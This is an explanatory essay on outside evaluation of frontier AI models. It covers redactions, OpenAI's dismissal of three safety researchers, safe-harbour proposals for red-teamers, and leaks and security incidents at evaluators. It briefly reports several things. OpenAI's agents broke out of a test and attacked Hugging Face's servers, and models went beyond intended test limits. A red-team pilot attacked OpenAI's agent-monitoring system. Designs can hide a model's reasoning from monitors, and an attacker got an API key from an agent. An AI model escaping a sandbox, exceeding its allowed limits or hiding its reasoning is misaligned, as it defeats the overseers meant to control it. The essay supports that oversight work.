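OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company said outside groups could assess its models during training, not just before launch. Constantin notes that this announcement named no partner, set no terms, and mentioned office access only as a possibility for the most sensitive work.

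In a pilot that followed, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. In a report dated 22 October, METR says the pair found several new vulnerabilities. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

OpenAI may have had a good reason for redacting, since a detailed description of a hole in a monitoring system could help an attacker, at least until the company closes it. But such a finding also makes a company look careless, and readers of the published report can't tell which concern led to a redaction.

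An outside evaluator who has seen the unredacted report can help readers judge a developer's redactions. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but they don't have to rely only on the developer's word. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions, four made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it suggested a more accurate label for the public-safety redaction. It thought that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about some information in one of them.

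### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The three were employees, not outside testers, but the dispute is about what a company's staff may tell the outsiders who check its work.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help study the records. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Korbak was their main technical contact.

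On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

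OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI did not publicly say what information the researchers had mishandled.

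The three safety researchers OpenAI fired all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

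Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

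A researcher can break a rule about approved channels without revealing a secret, so OpenAI may be right that its policies were broken, and the researchers may also be right that nothing confidential got out. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether anything confidential got out. The disappearing messages make this harder to determine, because they could equally have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

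OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that then, too, it was unclear what information was involved. When a company does not explain which disclosure was wrong, cautious employees may tell outside evaluators as little as possible. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. The three urged OpenAI in a letter to its safety committees to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

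Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to this, since employees may share everything outside a few listed categories. Employees can check the list before speaking, though it will not settle every case.

### Smaller circles and weaker checks

A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by admitting fewer testers and telling them less. But evaluators may need the information most worth protecting. Balesni and Korbak worried about new architectures that would let a model reason for longer without writing its steps down. Architecture is one of the subjects that Anthropic's staff are not allowed to discuss in detail with METR. METR could still notice if a model's written reasoning became shorter or stopped matching its behaviour. But it would find it harder to warn that a planned design was likely to cause this,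 and by the time the model existed, the company would already have paid to train it.

Evaluators who depend on access also have a reason to go easy on the companies that grant it. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies showed METR their most capable internal models and much private information. They could not veto the public report, but each could leave the project silently before approving the use of its information.

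METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected that silent exit option and how hard it argued against redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful evaluator might have left out a weak claim anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR has no fee to lose and tens of millions of dollars in other funding, so a small evaluator hoping for its next invitation probably feels this pressure more. The artists who complained that OpenAI was using them for publicity made their complaint public only after they had decided to give up their access to Sora.

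Some proposals aim to give evaluators deep access while limiting leaks. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that auditors need a model's weights to do good work but might leak them. It suggests borrowing the secure rooms that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Visitors there hand over their phones and belongings, guards control the door, and staff regularly search the soundproofed room for hidden devices.

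A secure room would make it very difficult to copy a model's files. It would do less to protect the model's architecture, because a visitor can remember a design and describe it later. It would also be inconvenient for evaluators who run thousands of automated tests from their own offices, and a developer who ran the room would decide when they could enter.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Most people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They use public versions, and a company may suspend their accounts if their tests look like misuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a company's promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend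 those researchers' accounts for such testing.

The company would need a way to recognise such researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve them, or giving researchers a fair way to appeal against a suspension. They argue that the companies' own researcher-access programs are not an adequate substitute, partly because a company can favour the people it likes.

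In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on the way they are reported in computer security. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow agreed rules, companies would run disclosure programs with legal protection for researchers, and a shared centre would pass reports to every developer affected. The shared centre matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's models too.

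One objection to the proposal is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. A request for working malware looks the same whoever sends it, and making a company wait before suspending an account gives a real attacker more time. Requiring university approval beforehand would help, but it would exclude some independent researchers, who are among the people the proposal is meant to protect. An appeal after a suspension is open to everyone, but the researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting. Appeals seem better for most tests on public models, because anyone can already send the same prompts, but it makes sense to check people before giving them access to models without safeguards.

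A safe harbour would also do little for early-access testers who fear losing their place, because a company can promise not to sue a critic and still not invite that person to test the next model. A right to publish, like METR's, combined with a fixed period of access, would protect them better. Reporting a flaw doesn't require lending a login to a friend or posting a model's files, so a developer could adopt a safe harbour for reporting flaws without making such leaks more acceptable.

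### Have professional evaluators leaked models?

There appears to be no public record of a government tester or an established independent evaluator such as METR leaking a model's weights or access to a model. The nearest known case is the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, in which someone evaluating Anthropic's models under contract reportedly shared their access. This would count as a leak by a professional evaluator only if that term includes contractors a developer hires to rate its models.

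According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR warns staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, because someone could then work out by elimination which models they do have access to. It also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

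Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it described that August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A bug had silently disabled the login page. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits from the developer. The key worked only for public models.

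METR was slow to notice partly because it was used to heavy traffic and strange errors from its own evaluations. Someone who steals an evaluator's key can therefore hide among legitimate tests, much as the Mythos group may have done. The key also had no spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and started monitoring for unusual use.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. In the same period, a bug in METR's public viewer for test results exposed unpublished data, including some answers from sensitive models that were there by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never found it, and says it has no evidence that they saw any private data. The two incidents show why a developer has to consider risks from an evaluator's computers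 as well as from its staff, although neither was a leak by a tester.

Evaluations by outside groups can also cause problems other than leaks. In August, OpenAI (2026) said it would review its approach to outside testing after its models went beyond the intended limits of tests at AISI and the security company Irregular.

The lack of reported leaks is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, partly because there have been few evaluators. Nobody has published the real number, but suppose, for illustration, that 200 people have held this kind of access and no leak has been reported. If each had a 1.5% chance of leaking and every leak became public, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). The record cannot rule out a leak rate of 1.5%, which is 15 times the 0.1% used in the earlier examples. If only one leak in five becomes public, it cannot rule out a rate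 of about 7%.

Many leaks by evaluators would probably stay private. The public knows about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because someone posted the files where anyone could download them. An evaluator who lends a login to a friend leaves no files for the public to find, and the developer can end the sharing by disabling the login. The developer then has little reason to announce that its safety tester was careless, the evaluator has a reputation to protect, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent either side's staff from discussing the incident. A government institute might also classify it.
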